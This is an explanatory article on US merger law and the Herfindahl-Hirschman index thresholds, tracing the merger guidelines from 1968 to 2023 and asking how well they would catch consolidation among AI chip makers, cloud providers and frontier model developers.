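# Herfindahl thresholds and AI mergers: whether US merger screens can catch consolidation in compute and frontier models

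## Merger law, the Herfindahl index and the AI supply chain

United States antitrust law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) enforce this rule. They rely largely on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) to decide which mergers to presume unlawful. The index measures concentration, the extent to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales. It is near 0 when a market has very many small sellers and reaches 10,000 when one firm makes all the sales.

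Courts shaped this method in cases about banks, coal mines and drilling rigs. Lawyers and economists disagree about how well it suits companies that design AI chips, rent out computing capacity or develop large AI models. Defenders think the thresholds work if the agencies define the market carefully. Some critics think the thresholds miss the contracts and investments that tie cloud companies to model developers. Others think concentration figures are misleading in an industry where companies' positions change so fast.

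### What Section 7 forbids and how a case runs

The basic prohibition in US merger law is Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids purchases of shares or assets whose effect may be to lessen competition substantially or to tend to create a monopoly. The word "may" is important because a judge usually hears a Section 7 case before the merger closes, and so has to predict its effects.

*U. S. v. Philadelphia Nat. Bank*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1963, gave the government a shortcut for predicting a merger's effect on competition. Philadelphia National Bank wanted to merge with Girard, a competitor in the same city. To measure their combined share, the Court first had to settle what the banks sold and where. It treated commercial banking, including loans, checking accounts and trust services, as one product, and four counties around Philadelphia as the area. Lawyers call this combination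 of product and area the relevant market. (The agencies often define one with the hypothetical monopolist test, which checks whether a sole seller of the products would profitably worsen its terms.) The justices admitted that the four-county area was a compromise, since large borrowers looked for credit well outside it and very small ones barely left their own neighbourhood.

The merged bank would have held at least 30 percent of that market. The Court held that a merger which creates a firm with an undue market share and significantly raises concentration is "so inherently likely to lessen competition substantially" that judges must block it unless evidence clearly shows otherwise. Antitrust lawyers call this rule the structural presumption. The justices defended it partly on practical grounds, reasoning that companies need to be able to predict whether a deal is legal and that an unlimited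 economic inquiry could defeat Congress's intent in strengthening the statute in 1950. They set no general cut-off, writing that 30 percent was enough and that a smaller share would not prove a merger lawful. They also thought that preventing even slight increases in concentration matters more where concentration is already high, which bears directly on markets with few sellers.

A presumption can fail, however. Judge Thomas (1990), in *U.S. v. Baker Hughes Inc*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington, set out the sequence that a case follows:

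1. The government shows that the merger would lead to undue concentration in a relevant market, which establishes the presumption.
2. The merging firms must then produce evidence that the concentration figures give a poor picture of the merger's likely effect.
3. If they succeed, the government must produce further evidence of harm. It also has to persuade the court on the whole record, a burden that stays with the government from beginning to end.

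In the drilling-rig case, Tamrock, a Finnish-owned maker of hydraulic rigs for drilling hard rock underground, proposed to buy a French competitor, Secoma. The government proved that the US market was highly concentrated and that the deal would make it more so. It lost because the trial judge found that the statistics were misleading, that the buyers of rigs were sophisticated, and that other firms could enter the market, and the government had nothing further to offer. On appeal, it argued that merging firms should be able to rebut the presumption only with a clear showing that new competitors would enter quickly and effectively. The appeals court refused. Thomas described concentration as "a convenient starting point", and the court reasoned that the government's rule would exclude other relevant evidence and in effect make the defendants prove their innocence.

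Thomas relied partly on *General Dynamics*, a 1974 Supreme Court case about a merger between two leading coal producers. After the merger, the two largest firms would have controlled about half of all sales. But one of the merging companies had very little coal left in the ground and had already promised it to customers under long-term contracts. Its past sales therefore overstated its strength as a future competitor, and the government lost. An AI developer with high revenue today but no secured supply of chips for its next model could make the same argument.

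The two decisions are in some tension. In 1963 the Supreme Court required evidence "clearly showing" that the merger was harmless, but in 1990 the appeals court rejected a "clear showing" as too heavy a demand. The agencies now say that the further the figures lie above the thresholds, the stronger the rebuttal evidence must be. On any of these readings, a high index gives the government an initial advantage, but the firms can still win.

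The agencies also need a court's help to stop a deal. The DOJ has always had to seek a final injunction from a federal judge. The FTC traditionally began a case before its own administrative tribunal and asked a federal judge only to pause the merger in the meantime. It now brings merger challenges only in federal court, according to *FTC's New Litigation Strategy Sticks* (Nagley, 2026). Its first win under the new approach came on August 14, 2026. After a seven-day trial (FTC, 2026), a New York judge permanently blocked Henkel, the maker of Loctite adhesives, from buying its rival Liquid Nails for $725 million.

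The FTC's Henkel complaint made the usual allegation that the merger would significantly increase concentration, to a level unlawful under both the case law and the agencies' guidelines. That allegation depended on a narrow market definition. Nagley notes that the FTC counted only construction adhesives sold through home centres and hardware stores, and left out distributors, which carry more brands but mostly serve professionals buying in bulk. The judge's opinion was still under seal in late August, so outsiders could not yet tell how much weight the judge had given the concentration figures.

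### The index and the current thresholds

The HHI is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in the relevant market. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 40 percent contributes 1,600 points, while four firms with 10 percent each contribute 400 in total.

The effect of a merger follows from simple algebra. Suppose two firms have shares *a* and *b*. Before the merger they contribute *a*² + *b*² to the index. Afterwards one firm has the share *a* + *b* and contributes

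(*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*².

If two firms with market shares *a* and *b* merge and no other firm's share changes, the Herfindahl index rises by exactly 2*ab*. This calculation uses pre-merger shares and assumes that the merged firm keeps all the customers of both. It does not forecast prices or rivals' reactions.

The current thresholds are in Guideline 1 of the Merger Guidelines, which the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued jointly in December 2023. The agencies presume a merger unlawful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm a market share above 30 percent. The 1,800 and 100 figures date from 1982. The agencies replaced them with 2,500 and 200 in 2010 and restored them in 2023.

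An imaginary market has five firms, with shares of 35, 30, 20, 12 and 3 percent. Its Herfindahl index before any merger is 1,225 + 900 + 400 + 144 + 9 = 2,678. How much a merger raises the index depends on which firms merge.

| Shares of the merging firms | Change in HHI (2*ab*) | HHI after merger | Merged share | Presumed unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 3 | 72 | 2,750 | 15% | No |
| 20 and 3 | 120 | 2,798 | 23% | Yes, on the index |
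| 35 and 3 | 210 | 2,888 | 38% | Yes, on both tests |
| 20 and 12 | 480 | 3,158 | 32% | Yes, on both tests |

The smallest firm is the target in three of the four deals, so whether the agencies presume harm in those deals depends on the size of the buyer. A firm with half the market crosses the 100-point line by buying any rival with more than 1 percent, while a firm with a tenth of the market can buy a rival with up to 5 percent without crossing it. The purchase by the firm with 20 percent would also have avoided the presumption under the 2010 thresholds, because it adds 120 points and the threshold was 200.

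All four deals leave the index above 1,800, and this result does not depend on the market shares chosen. For a given number of firms, the index is lowest when all are the same size, where it equals 10,000 divided by the number of firms. Five equal firms give 2,000, and six give 1,667. Any merger that leaves five or fewer sellers therefore puts the index above 1,800, however evenly they divide the market. In an industry with few sellers, the level of the index settles very little, so the argument shifts to how much the merger raises the index and how the market is defined.

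The 30 percent test matters mainly where one large firm faces many small ones. If a firm with 26 percent of the market buys one with 6 percent, and seventeen others have 4 percent each, the HHI after the merger is only 1,296. The agencies would still presume harm, because the merged share is 32 percent and the HHI rises by 312. They cite *Philadelphia National Bank* for this test but apply it to smaller increases in concentration. The Court's figures imply that the bank merger would have raised the HHI by more than 400 points, while the agencies now require only 100.

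The Department of Justice page says the agencies can count significant competitors instead of using market shares. It recommends this method where shares are hard to measure or where a wide gap separates the main firms from the rest. Both conditions could well arise in AI.

The merger guidelines state enforcement policy and do not bind courts. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises Congress, considered it unclear whether judges would accept the 2023 version's greater emphasis on market structure. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025), a law firm analysis, found that courts had cited the new guidelines mostly for basic propositions that differ little from earlier versions, largely because the agencies had not yet brought cases on the more aggressive new theories. The structural presumption has a firmer legal basis than the specific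 numerical thresholds, because the presumption comes from the Supreme Court and the agencies set the thresholds.

The 2023 guidelines remain the agencies' current text, although many observers had not expected them to outlast the administration that wrote them. WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) records that the leaders of both agencies confirmed on February 18, 2025 that the guidelines would stay in effect. In a memorandum of that date, *Merger Guidelines*, the new FTC chairman, Ferguson (2025), told his staff to keep using them. The Henkel complaint relied on them ten months later, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide updated in July 2026, describes them as still shaping merger review.

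### Notification and legality

Whether firms must report a merger is a separate question from whether the merger is lawful, though public discussion of AI deals often confuses the two. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires firms to report mergers based mainly on the value of the deal and the size of the parties. As Chambers points out, the filing thresholds include no test of market share. A company may therefore have to report a very large purchase in an industry where it has no rivals, but not the purchase of a small direct competitor, even if that purchase pushes concentration far above the HHI thresholds.

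A merger can still be illegal after the parties report it. They must usually wait 30 days after filing before they close. If the agencies neither ask for more information nor sue, the waiting period expires and the parties receive no formal approval. No statute of limitations applies, so the agencies can investigate a deal later, even one they examined and let through. They can also challenge deals that nobody had to report. They have done so fairly rarely, and undoing a completed merger is much harder than stopping a proposed one. The notification rules therefore strongly affect which deals the agencies review in time to stop them, though they don't determine which deals are illegal.

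### Three layers of the AI supply chain

An AI model depends on a chain of suppliers, which falls roughly into three layers.

The first is AI chips, processors that carry out the many parallel calculations needed to train and run a model. Nvidia is the leading seller, and AMD is its best-known direct competitor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design chips, chiefly for their own data centres. Broadcom helps other companies design custom chips. Most of these firms rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture their chips.

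Cloud compute is the second layer. Cloud providers install chips in data centres and rent out the processing capacity, or compute. The largest are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They compete with Oracle and newer specialists such as CoreWeave, which built its business on renting out Nvidia's chips.

The third layer is frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that perform at or near the best level available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American developers. Meta also competes with them, as does xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish models that anyone can download and run.

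Google works in all three layers, and several other firms work in two or more. As a result, many companies in the chain buy essential inputs from a competitor.

| Supplier | Customer | What the customer buys | Where the two compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Google, Amazon, Microsoft | Chips for cloud data centres | AI chips, since all three customers design their own |
| Google | Anthropic | Cloud compute, including Google's chips | Frontier models (Gemini and Claude) |
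| Amazon | Anthropic | Cloud compute, including Amazon's chips | AI models (Nova and Claude) |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Cloud compute | AI models and assistants (Copilot and ChatGPT) |

These double relationships complicate the distinction between horizontal and vertical mergers, on which the whole method depends. A horizontal merger joins firms that compete in the same relevant market, as Nvidia and AMD do, while a vertical merger joins a supplier and a customer. If Nvidia bought CoreWeave, the deal would be largely vertical, because Nvidia sells chips and CoreWeave rents out computers that contain them.

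In a purely vertical merger, the formula 2*ab* gives a change in HHI of zero, however dominant each firm may be in its own layer. The buyer has no share of the target's market and the target has none of the buyer's, so either *a* or *b* is zero in each market. The government therefore has to prove harm in some other way, typically by showing that the merged firm could cut rivals off from something they need or charge them more for it. The federal appeals court in Washington said in 2019, when it let AT&T keep Time Warner, that the government cannot use concentration statistics as a short cut in vertical cases because such mergers produce no immediate change in market shares.

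Many AI mergers would be both horizontal and vertical. If Amazon bought Anthropic, it would acquire a competitor in AI models and a large customer for its cloud and chips. The agencies could calculate the change in HHI for AI models, where the two companies overlap, but that figure would not account for Amazon's position in cloud compute or the other developers that rent capacity from it.

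## The 1982 thresholds and how they were revised

In 2023, the agencies restored the 1982 figures of 1,800 and 100 points and described the change as a return to the original thresholds. They left out much of what had accompanied those figures in 1982, including parts that dealt with very large companies buying small competitors, a common kind of deal in technology.

### Merger policy before the index

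Section 7 enforcement was at its strictest in the 1960s. In *Von's Grocery* (1966), the Supreme Court ruled against the merger of two Los Angeles supermarket chains that together made less than a tenth of the city's grocery sales. Justice Potter Stewart complained that the only consistency he could find in Section 7 decisions was that "the Government always wins". The merger raised the four largest grocers' share of the market from 24.4 to 28.8 percent, and the Herfindahl index after it was below 300, according to a 2023 column from the business news site PYMNTS. Two firms that together hold less than 10 percent of a market can add at most 50 points to the index by merging, so no version of the thresholds since 1982 would have flagged the deal.

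Two years later, Attorney General Ramsey Clark issued the Justice Department's first merger guidelines. The *1968 Merger Guidelines* rested on the theory that a market's structure largely controls how its firms behave, and that a few large sellers will tend to avoid vigorous price competition. The Department measured structure with the four-firm concentration ratio, the combined share of the four largest firms. For markets above and below a ratio of about 75 percent, it listed the pairs of market shares at which it would ordinarily sue. The last column below shows each pair as a change in HHI, which the Department did not yet use.

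| Share of the four largest firms | Buyer's share | Target's share | Equivalent change in HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 4% | 4% | 32 |
| 75% or more | 10% | 2% | 40 |
| 75% or more | 15% | 1% | 30 |
| Under 75% | 5% | 5% | 50 |
| Under 75% | 10% | 4% | 80 |
| Under 75% | 15% | 3% | 90 |
| Under 75% | 20% | 2% | 80 |
| Under 75% | 25% | 1% | 50 |

Every pair in the table falls short of the 100 points that the agencies now require. The Department was stricter still where concentration was rising. If the largest firms' combined share had grown by about 7 percentage points over five to ten years, it would ordinarily challenge any of their purchases of a firm with 2 percent or more of the market. Business Law Today's *Progression and Retrogression in Antitrust Scrutiny under the Merger Guidelines* notes that this rule disappeared in the 1980s. The agencies brought trends back as a factor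 in 2023, but without a numerical test.

Two exceptions in the 1968 document are relevant to AI. The Department warned that its figures might not suit industries in which basic technological change left "current market boundaries and market structure of uncertain significance". In such cases it might allow a merger that exceeded the figures, or sue to block one that fell below them. It also expected to challenge some purchases of firms with very small market shares, such as a leading company's acquisition of a newcomer with a patent on a much better product.

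The weakest part of the 1968 scheme was how it defined markets. A market was any group of sales whose sellers had some advantage, not necessarily a large one, over other sellers. Where several geographic areas seemed reasonable, the Department preferred to challenge a merger that looked illegal in any one of them. The share tables were strict, but market boundaries were so flexible that merging firms had little idea whether the Department would challenge them.

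### What changed in 1982

The Justice Department's *1982 Merger Guidelines* (1982) introduced both a new way of drawing markets and a new measure of concentration.

The Department adopted the hypothetical monopolist test to define the market. It started with the merging firm's product and whatever customers already treated as a good substitute. It then assumed a lasting price rise of 5 percent and estimated how many buyers would switch to something else within a year. If enough would switch to make the rise unprofitable, the Department added the products they would turn to and repeated the test. The market was complete once a sole seller of everything in it could profitably raise the price. The Department defined the geographic market in a similar way.

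The Department replaced the four-firm ratio with the HHI as its measure of concentration. The four-firm ratio can be the same for very different markets. Suppose one market has four firms with 20 percent each and twenty with 1 percent each, while another has one firm with 65 percent, three with 5 percent each and twenty with 1 percent each. The four-firm ratio is 80 percent in both, but the HHI is 1,620 in the first and 4,320 in the second. The ratio also changes little after some large mergers. If two of the 20 percent firms in the first market merge, the HHI rises by 800 points, but the ratio rises only from 80 to 81 percent because a firm with 1 percent moves into fourth place.

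The Department divided markets into three zones according to the level of the HHI after the merger:

- **Below 1,000.** The Department called these markets unconcentrated, comparable to ten or more firms of equal size, and was unlikely to challenge any merger in them.
- **Between 1,000 and 1,800.** It was unlikely to challenge a merger that raised the index by less than 100 points, and more likely than not to challenge one that raised it by more.
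- **Above 1,800.** In these highly concentrated markets, comparable to about six equal firms at most, it was unlikely to act on an increase of less than 50 points. Between 50 and 100 points the decision depended on other evidence, and from 100 points upwards a challenge was likely.

A merger between firms with 25 and 2 percent of the market adds about 100 points to the index, as does a merger between two firms with 7 percent each. Two firms with 5 percent each add 50 points. The Department now tolerated mergers roughly twice as large as it had in 1968, although its highly concentrated zone began at a slightly lower level of concentration. It estimated that 1,000 and 1,800 points corresponded to four-firm ratios of about 50 and 70 percent, while the 1968 line for highly concentrated markets had been 75 percent.

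That estimate came from a study of how firm sizes vary within markets. The study translated one measure of concentration into another and did not show that competition weakens at either point. The Department acknowledged that the divisions "suggest greater precision than is possible with the available economic tools and information" and that mergers just above and just below a threshold raise similar concerns.

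The Department therefore used the zones to sort cases. It then considered how easily new firms could enter, whether the target was an unusually disruptive competitor, and how easily the remaining firms could collude. It thought rapid technological change might make collusion harder, which would favour merging AI companies. It also recognised that a firm's current sales can understate its importance, especially if it owns new patents it has not yet exploited, and this would count against those companies.

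The Department would not excuse a merger on the ground that it created a strong third firm in a market dominated by one or two. It acknowledged some economic evidence that such mergers can increase competition, but it was not prepared to weigh that possible gain against a certain and substantial rise in concentration. Two smaller cloud providers that wanted to merge to challenge the market leaders would be making the same argument.

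### The leading firm proviso

The 1982 zones reflected a concern with collusion, so they suited markets with several large sellers better than markets with one dominant firm. A company with 40 percent of sales adds only 80 points to the index when it buys a competitor with 1 percent. The Department would probably not have challenged such a deal in the middle zone, and the outcome would have been uncertain in the top zone.

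The Department closed this gap with the leading firm proviso. It was likely to challenge the market leader's purchase of any firm with at least 1 percent of the market if the leader had at least 35 percent and was about twice as large as the second-largest firm. A dominant company does not need its rivals' cooperation to raise prices, so the Department would disregard evidence that collusion was difficult. It expected the rule to do little harm, because the owners of small firms could still sell to other buyers.

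The proviso mattered mainly for leaders with 35 to 50 percent of the market, because a firm with half the market already reached the general rule's 100-point threshold by buying a competitor with 1 percent. In 1984 the Department dropped the requirement that the leader be twice the size of the second firm, which extended the proviso to markets with two large firms of similar size.

The next revision, in 1992, dropped it. The new guidelines kept the figure of 35 percent but applied it to the merging firms' combined share, as one sign that customers might see the two firms as their first and second choices. The concern had moved from dominance in general to unilateral effects, meaning harm from the loss of competition between the merging firms, without any collusion.

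### The revisions from 1984 to 2023

All the HHI levels in this table are levels after the merger.

| Year | Concentration lines | Increase that counted against a merger | Mergers the government expected to leave alone | Rule for large firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Four-firm ratio of 75% | Pairs of shares, worth 30 to 90 points | No general rule | Buyer with 25% or more (15% in concentrated markets) and target with 1% |
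| 1982 | HHI of 1,000 and 1,800 | Over 100 in the middle zone; 100 in the top zone, with 50 to 100 open | HHI below 1,000; increase under 100 in the middle zone or 50 in the top zone | Leader with 35%, about twice the second firm, and target with 1% |
| 1984 | Same | Over 100 in the middle zone; over 50 in the top zone | Same | Leader with 35% and target with 1% |
| 1992 | Same | Concern over 100 in the middle zone or 50 in the top zone; presumption over 100 in the top zone | Same | No leading firm rule |
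| 2010 | HHI of 1,500 and 2,500 | Concern over 100 in both zones; presumption over 200 in the top zone | HHI below 1,500; increase under 100 | No leading firm rule |
| 2023 | HHI of 1,800 | Presumption over 100 | None stated | Merged share over 30% and increase over 100 |

The thresholds stayed the same from 1982 to 2010, but the guidance on how to apply them changed. The Justice Department's *1984 Merger Guidelines* used firmer language on highly concentrated markets. The Department was now likely to challenge a merger that raised the index by more than 50 points. If a merger added more than 100 points and left the index well above 1,800, other factors would justify allowing it only in extraordinary cases. The Department also stressed that concentration data were only a starting point. It gave the example of a firm without access to an important new technology, whose past market share would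 overstate its future strength.

Before 1992, the thresholds indicated when the Justice Department was likely to sue. That year, the Department and the FTC issued joint guidelines that introduced a presumption. If a merger raised the HHI by more than 100 points, to a level above 1,800, the agencies presumed that it was likely to create or strengthen market power unless other evidence showed otherwise.

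In 2010 the Justice Department and the FTC raised the thresholds for the presumption to an index of 2,500 and an increase of 200 points. They wrote that the thresholds were not "a rigid screen" separating harmless mergers from harmful ones. They also gave more weight to concentration where market shares had been stable, reasoning that a concentrated market can be very competitive if shares move substantially within a short time. Carl Shapiro, a Berkeley economist who helped draft the 2010 version, writes in *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines* (2024) that the stated aim of the higher figures was to close the gap between the published thresholds and the cases the agencies brought. He also notes that the revision removed an oddity in the older scheme, where the region of safety and the region of likely challenge met at a single point. A merger that added 99 points and left the index at 1,790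 was safe, while one that added 101 and left it at 1,810 was likely to be challenged.

### How far 2023 was a return

According to the 2023 Merger Guidelines, the agencies restored the old thresholds because they thought these better reflected both the law and the risk of harm, "based on experience and evidence developed since" 2010. Shapiro objects that the agencies identified none of this evidence, and that studies of past mergers are not precise enough to support the change. His objection is reasonable, but it applies almost as well to the 2010 threshold of 2,500, which the agencies chose to match their existing practice. Economists have not found that harm begins at any of these thresholds.

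Whether the agencies actually returned to the 1982 scheme is easier to check. If a market has *n* firms of equal size and two of them merge, the HHI afterwards is

10,000 × (*n* + 2) / *n*².

A merger between two of seven equal firms leaves the index at 1,837, which is high enough to raise the presumption today. With eight equal firms the index would be 1,563, which is too low. Under the 2010 thresholds, the presumption applied only in markets of five or fewer equal firms. In 1982, the Department was more likely than not to challenge a merger even in a market of eleven equal firms, where it would raise the index by 165 points to 1,074. By this comparison, the agencies have only partly returned to the 1982 standard.

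The current thresholds differ from those of 1982 in their treatment of the old middle zone. For example, if firms with 15 and 5 percent merge in a market that also contains two firms with 20 percent each, three with 10 percent each and ten with 1 percent each, the index rises by 150 points to 1,510. In 1982 the Department would more likely than not have challenged this merger, and under the 2010 version it would still have been among those that often warrant scrutiny. It now raises no presumption against the merger, because the index stays below 1,800 and the merged firm has only 20 percent of the market. The agencies may still sue if other evidence shows that the two firms compete closely.

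This gap probably matters less for AI than for industries with many mid-sized firms, since a merger that leaves five or fewer sellers always puts the index over 1,800. In such markets, the loss of the leading firm proviso matters more. If a company with 40 percent of the market buys a rival with 1 percent, the index rises by 80 points. The 1982 proviso covered that deal if the second-largest firm had about 20 percent or less. The deal meets neither of today's tests, since each requires an increase of more than 100 points. This second gap is narrow, though, because a leader with 40 percent now exceeds the threshold if it buys a rival with more than 1.25 percent. Under the 2010 figures, the cutoff was 2.5 percent. A leader could make several purchases just below the threshold, but the agencies now say they may examine a series of acquisitions as a whole.

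Shapiro favours a rule against acquisitions by dominant firms. In 2022 he and Nancy Rose suggested a presumption of harm whenever a firm with at least 50 percent of a market buys a rival with at least 1 percent. The 2023 thresholds already cover every such deal except one where the shares are exactly 50 and 1 percent, because that deal adds exactly 100 points to the Herfindahl index and the thresholds require an increase of more than 100.

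None of these rules catches the purchase of a start-up that has a promising model or chip but hardly any sales. The start-up's share is close to zero, so buying it barely raises the HHI. The 1968 exception for a newcomer with an important patent dealt with this problem more directly than any later threshold. In 2010 the agencies offered a partial solution, using projected shares when an established firm buys a recent or potential entrant.

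The 2023 guidelines are stricter than earlier versions in that they have no safe harbours. From 1982 to 2010, the guidelines named classes of merger that the government was unlikely to challenge or that ordinarily needed no further analysis, and the 2010 version was more generous than those before it. The buyer of a tiny AI company could once cite such a statement. Shapiro understands that the agencies removed the safe harbours so that they could argue in court against mergers between firms with low shares. He doubts this will work, since he cannot easily imagine a judge blocking a merger of two firms with single-digit shares in a market with an HHI below 1,000. He also finds the removal inconsistent with the agencies' view that higher figures indicate greater danger, since very low figures should then indicate less.

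The 1982 guidelines had no counterpart to the 30 percent test either. Shapiro, too, objects that the HHI increase in *Philadelphia National Bank* was far larger than 100 points, and he adds that the Court also relied on a jump in the two largest banks' combined share, from 44 to 59 percent. He contrasts this with a market where two firms have 30 percent each and one of them buys a rival with 2 percent. The top two firms' combined share rises only from 60 to 62 percent, but the HHI rises by 120 points and the agencies presume harm. The case therefore supports the test less strongly than the citation suggests, although the agencies can rely on the Court's separate remark that even slight increases matter in concentrated markets.

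### Printed thresholds and actual cases

The mergers that the government challenges in court are usually far from the thresholds. In *Judicial Response to the 2010 Horizontal Merger Guidelines*, Shapiro and Shelanski (2021) read every federal court decision on a horizontal merger from about ten years before the 2010 revision to ten years after it and recorded the concentration levels that the government alleged.

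| Period | Average increase in HHI | Average HHI after merger |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2010 | 1,987 | 6,535 |
| 2010 to 2020 | 1,938 | 5,805 |

A market divided equally between two firms has an HHI of 5,000, so the average case in both decades involved a more concentrated market. The average HHI fell slightly after the agencies raised the thresholds in 2010, whereas it should have risen if the higher thresholds had restrained them.

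These averages probably exaggerate how concentrated the markets were. Shapiro and Shelanski used the government's figures and took the highest where it offered several. The government also tends to litigate when it believes it can prove a narrow market with a very high index, while the companies expect the judge to prefer a broader market. Where the market is fairly clear, the two sides often settle, with the companies selling part of the business. The agencies settle far more cases than they take to trial, and no systematic data exist on concentration in the mergers they investigated. The averages also exclude deals that companies dropped, or never proposed, because a lawyer had calculated the index.

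Shapiro and Shelanski found only two merger challenges with an alleged HHI below 2,500 in the decade before 2010, when the lower thresholds were in force. The FTC lost both, one involving the coal producers Arch and Triton and the other the oil refiners Western Refining and Giant Industries. The article's explanations are not quite consistent. Shapiro and Shelanski first attribute both defeats to the judges' rejection of key parts of the FTC's market definition. They then write that the judge in the refinery case accepted that the presumption applied, but found the companies' defence convincing and the FTC's further evidence too weak. On either account, an HHI moderately above 1,800 did little to help the FTC in court.

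The record was much better at higher levels. The agencies won 15 of the 19 cases that federal courts decided in the ten years after the revision, compared with 8 of 13 in the previous decade. Shapiro and Shelanski warn against reading much into these rates, because so few mergers reach a judgment. Both men helped draft the 2010 guidelines, and Shapiro testified for the government in some of the cases, so they had an interest in finding that the revision worked well. Still, the decisions they describe show little sign of the feared weakening of the structural presumption. In one case, Bazaarvoice, a company that sold software for online product reviews, argued that the 2010 guidelines had made market shares less important, but the judge dismissed the argument.

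Courts did change in other ways, becoming more willing to accept that a merger can raise prices simply because two close competitors stop competing, and to define markets around particular groups of customers. Once the government established the presumption, it nearly always won. The best-known exception is the merger of T-Mobile and Sprint, which reduced the number of national mobile networks from four to three. A group of states challenged it and established the presumption, but lost because the judge accepted that Sprint was declining, that the merger would bring efficiencies, and that a sale of assets would help replace the lost competition.

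Shapiro later examined the horizontal mergers that the Biden administration had challenged in court by February 2024. The alleged concentration in those cases was still far above the 2010 thresholds, even though the administration considered earlier enforcement much too lax. He concludes that those thresholds had not constrained the agencies and that lowering them would probably change little. In his experience, market definition decides far more merger cases than the level of the index.

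*The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) attaches more weight to the lower figures, treating the stricter presumption as an important change that will last now that Ferguson has kept the guidelines for the sake of stability. The two assessments are compatible if the lower thresholds mainly affect the advice companies receive before they propose a deal. The thresholds remain largely untested in court, and in October 2025 Covington considered it too early to tell how much the new guidelines would change judges' analysis. An AI merger that added 120 points in a market at 1,900 would meet the guidelines' test, but the agencies would have few past victories at that level to cite.

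## The case that the thresholds work if markets are drawn with care

Defenders of the thresholds think that a large enough increase in concentration, measured in a sensible market, is a good reason to make the merging firms justify their deal, though they do not claim it proves harm. On its page about the first guideline, the Department of Justice calls this presumption "a highly administrable and useful tool" for identifying harmful mergers. Defenders base their case partly on the cost of running merger control and partly on economic theory and evidence about prices.

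### A cheap rule that shifts the burden

The agencies can examine only a small fraction of mergers closely. In fiscal year 2022 they could have demanded more information about 3,029 reported mergers and did so for 47. When staff choose which deals to pursue, they may have little more than rough market shares. Nocke and Whinston (2022), in *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers*, consider thresholds most useful when an agency has no reliable figures for profit margins, cost savings or how customers would switch between products. They also found that only 29 of 1,359 in-depth FTC reviews between 1996 and 2011 concerned an increase of less than 100 points in the index.

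At an event on January 14, 2026, Daniel Guarnera, director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, said that with limited resources the agency must weigh its chances of winning before it sues. Axinn's law firm report *AI, Private Equity, And Fixes That Work* (2026) says he and his deputy also promised to closely watch chips, data centres, electricity and other inputs to AI. The same month, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reported FTC lawyer Michael Franchak's view that the 2023 guidelines help the agency with AI mergers because the field is so volatile. Critics of concentration figures argue that this volatility makes the figures less useful. Franchak's remark supports the guidelines as a whole more than it supports the index, because they also include provisions other than the thresholds, such as a rule on buying potential competitors.

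The presumption also forces the merging firms to produce evidence. In a 2018 article in the Yale Law Journal, Herbert Hovenkamp, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Shapiro called this shift of the burden critical to effective enforcement. Shapiro criticises the 2023 figures but defends the presumption itself. He and Hovenkamp write that firms usually respond by arguing that the government has defined the market badly or that market shares exaggerate the danger, that new competitors would hold prices down, or that the merger will save enough money to offset the harm. The best evidence on all of these points tends to be in the firms' own files. For example, an AI developer that wanted to buy a competitor would know long before the agencies did how often the two had bid for the same customers and how much computing capacity each had secured for its next model.

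A published threshold may also stop bad deals before anyone proposes them. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it issued the 2023 guidelines, told Congress that deterring unlawful deals is "a real mark of success", as the legal news site JD Supra reported. Deterrence depends on companies believing that regulators will apply the thresholds. The PYMNTS column credits William Baxter, who ran the Antitrust Division in 1982, with making merger policy more predictable by keeping strictly to his own thresholds and using market definitions that others could reproduce. When Ferguson kept the 2023 guidelines, he wrote that no business can plan around guidance that may be scrapped after the next election.

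This argument is hard to test because nobody can count the deals that companies never proposed. *2023 Merger Guidelines and High Tech Merger Enforcement* (Snyder, 2026) found that the agencies did not sue to block any of the 41 deals that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft began between January 2024 and June 2026. Either successful deterrence or weak enforcement could explain that record.

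A simple rule will flag some harmless mergers. In simulated mergers, Wohlleben found that the 2023 thresholds missed fewer harmful deals than the 2010 thresholds but flagged far more harmless ones. Michael Kades, a deputy head of the Antitrust Division under the Biden administration, argued that Congress had already settled how to weigh these errors. He read the word "may" in Section 7 to mean that stopping harmful acquisitions matters more, at the margin, than allowing benign ones. The firms can also rebut the presumption, so a harmless deal that is flagged can still go ahead. But the delay can do harm in AI, where a target's best model may be out of date before a long investigation ends.

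### From concentration to profit margins

The economic argument starts with a model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Several firms sell an identical product. Each decides how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and the total determines a single market price. A firm that sells one more unit earns the price of that unit but slightly lowers the price of everything else it sells. A large firm loses more from this than a small one, so it holds back more output and earns a higher margin. If firm *i* has a market share *s*ᵢ and a cost of *c*ᵢ for each extra unit, it stops expanding when

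(*P* − *c*ᵢ) / *P* = *s*ᵢ / ε.

Here *P* is the price and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which total purchases fall when the market price rises by 1 percent. Multiplying each firm's margin by its share and adding the results gives

average margin = (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …) / ε = *H* / ε,

where *H* is the Herfindahl index written as a fraction, so that 10,000 points equal 1. With an index of 2,500 and an elasticity of 2, the average margin is 0.25 / 2, or 12.5 percent of the price. In the imaginary market used earlier, with shares of 35, 30, 20, 12 and 3 percent, the index of 2,678 implies an average margin of 13.4 percent. The largest firm earns 17.5 percent and the smallest earns 1.5 percent.

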